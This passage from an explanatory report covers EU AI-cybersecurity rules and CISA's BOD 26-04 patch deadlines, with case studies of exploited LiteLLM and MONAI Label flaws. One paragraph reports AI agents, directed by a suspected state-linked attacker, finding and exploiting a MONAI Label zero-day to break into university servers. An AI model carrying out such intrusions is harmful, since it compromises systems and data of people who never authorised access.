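The EU has reduced one overlap between its laws by aligning the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the amendment as applicable since August 2, 2026.

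The definition of a steward has also drawn criticism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not clearly exempting organisations that give a project only incidental support. The definition requires "sustained" and "systematic" support, so a company that fixes an occasional bug in vLLM is unlikely to qualify, though one that pays two engineers to work on it every day is more likely to. The Center nevertheless considers the final guidance much more practical than the draft.

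There is little evidence yet of whether the reporting duty works. The platform is in use, and ENISA upgraded it in November, but it has no automatic interface, so large companies still have to enter each report by hand. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028.

### Federal patch deadlines in the United States

CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021 and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix everything on it. In June 2026, it replaced that order with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four yes-or-no questions:

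- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three, and each agency has to answer the first. The answers can combine in 16 ways. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, gives deadlines that include these:

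| Flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In the catalogue and gives total control | 3 days, with a check for signs of a break-in |
| Not in the catalogue, but exposed, automatable and gives total control | 3 days |
| Most others in the catalogue | 14 days |
| Not exposed or in the catalogue, automatable, gives partial control | 60 days |
| "No" to all four questions | At the next major upgrade |

Summaries differ on when the shortest deadline applies. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, says it applies when the answer to all four questions is yes, whereas Tenable says yes to the second and fourth is enough. An agency should check CISA's own table, because a server that only staff can reach might otherwise get the wrong deadline.

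The directive's full timelines take effect on December 7, 2026, but CISA has already been giving short deadlines to individual entries. Two of them concern AI software:

| | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | MONAI Label, CVE-2026-133968 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version released | April | November 22 |
| First reported attack | July 7 | Around September 8 |
| Added to the catalogue | September 2 | November 23 |
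| Federal deadline | September 16 | November 26 |

The deadlines come from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) and Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). LiteLLM's authentication bypass did not give administrator rights, which probably explains why agencies had 14 days to fix it. The MONAI Label flaw could let an outsider run code on the server.

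MONAI Label is an open-source server that helps doctors and researchers mark up medical images. Like Ray, it came with authentication switched off and instructions not to expose it to the internet. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker gave AI agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain access. The agents themselves found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label and exploited it in about 11 minutes.

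A three-day deadline is strict, but it began 76 days after that attack campaign started. The catalogue lists only flaws with evidence of exploitation, so a listing comes too late to protect the first victims. An agency that installed LiteLLM updates as they came out would have been safe months before the listing. MONAI Label had no fixed release until the day before its listing, so until then only authentication or network limits could have helped.

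Meeting the deadline wasn't enough to make MONAI Label safe. *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (Jack, Suriq, 2026) reports that version 0.8.6 fixed the listed flaw, but version 0.8.8, released on November 25, fixed two more critical ones. An agency that patched on November 24 would have had to upgrade again.

CISA also told agencies to check for signs of a break-in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the recommended timetable. Agencies should identify affected systems within 2 hours of a listing, collect evidence before patching within 24 hours, and write a report on their findings within 72 hours. CISA says to stop using MONAI Label if no fix or workaround exists.

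### Who has to comply, and who does

The directive doesn't apply to private companies, state governments, national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Contractors have to follow it only if their contracts require it, though agencies must review those contracts. But FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require cloud providers to follow matching rules from December 7 and will revoke the approval of any that still don't comply after March 7, 2027. A company that sells hosted inference to an agency could therefore lose that business for patching too slowly.

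Tod Beardsley, who previously led CISA's vulnerability response section, and Colin Dupreay, both now at the security company runZero, call patching huge federal networks in three days "a Herculean task", though they consider it necessary. They also question what counts as "publicly exposed". If attackers discover a flaw in the firewall protecting a server, it is unclear whether the agency should treat the server as exposed and shorten its deadline.

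CISA responds to the complaint about burden by saying that agencies can postpone most of the work. Tenable reports that in a trial at one large civilian agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies can also get a longer deadline for some flaws by taking the affected system off the internet.

Evidence of compliance is weaker. Under the earlier directive, agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Tenable cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days. These figures aren't limited to federal agencies,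 and they predate the new directive, so they don't measure its effect. They do show that many organisations are far from meeting a three-day deadline.
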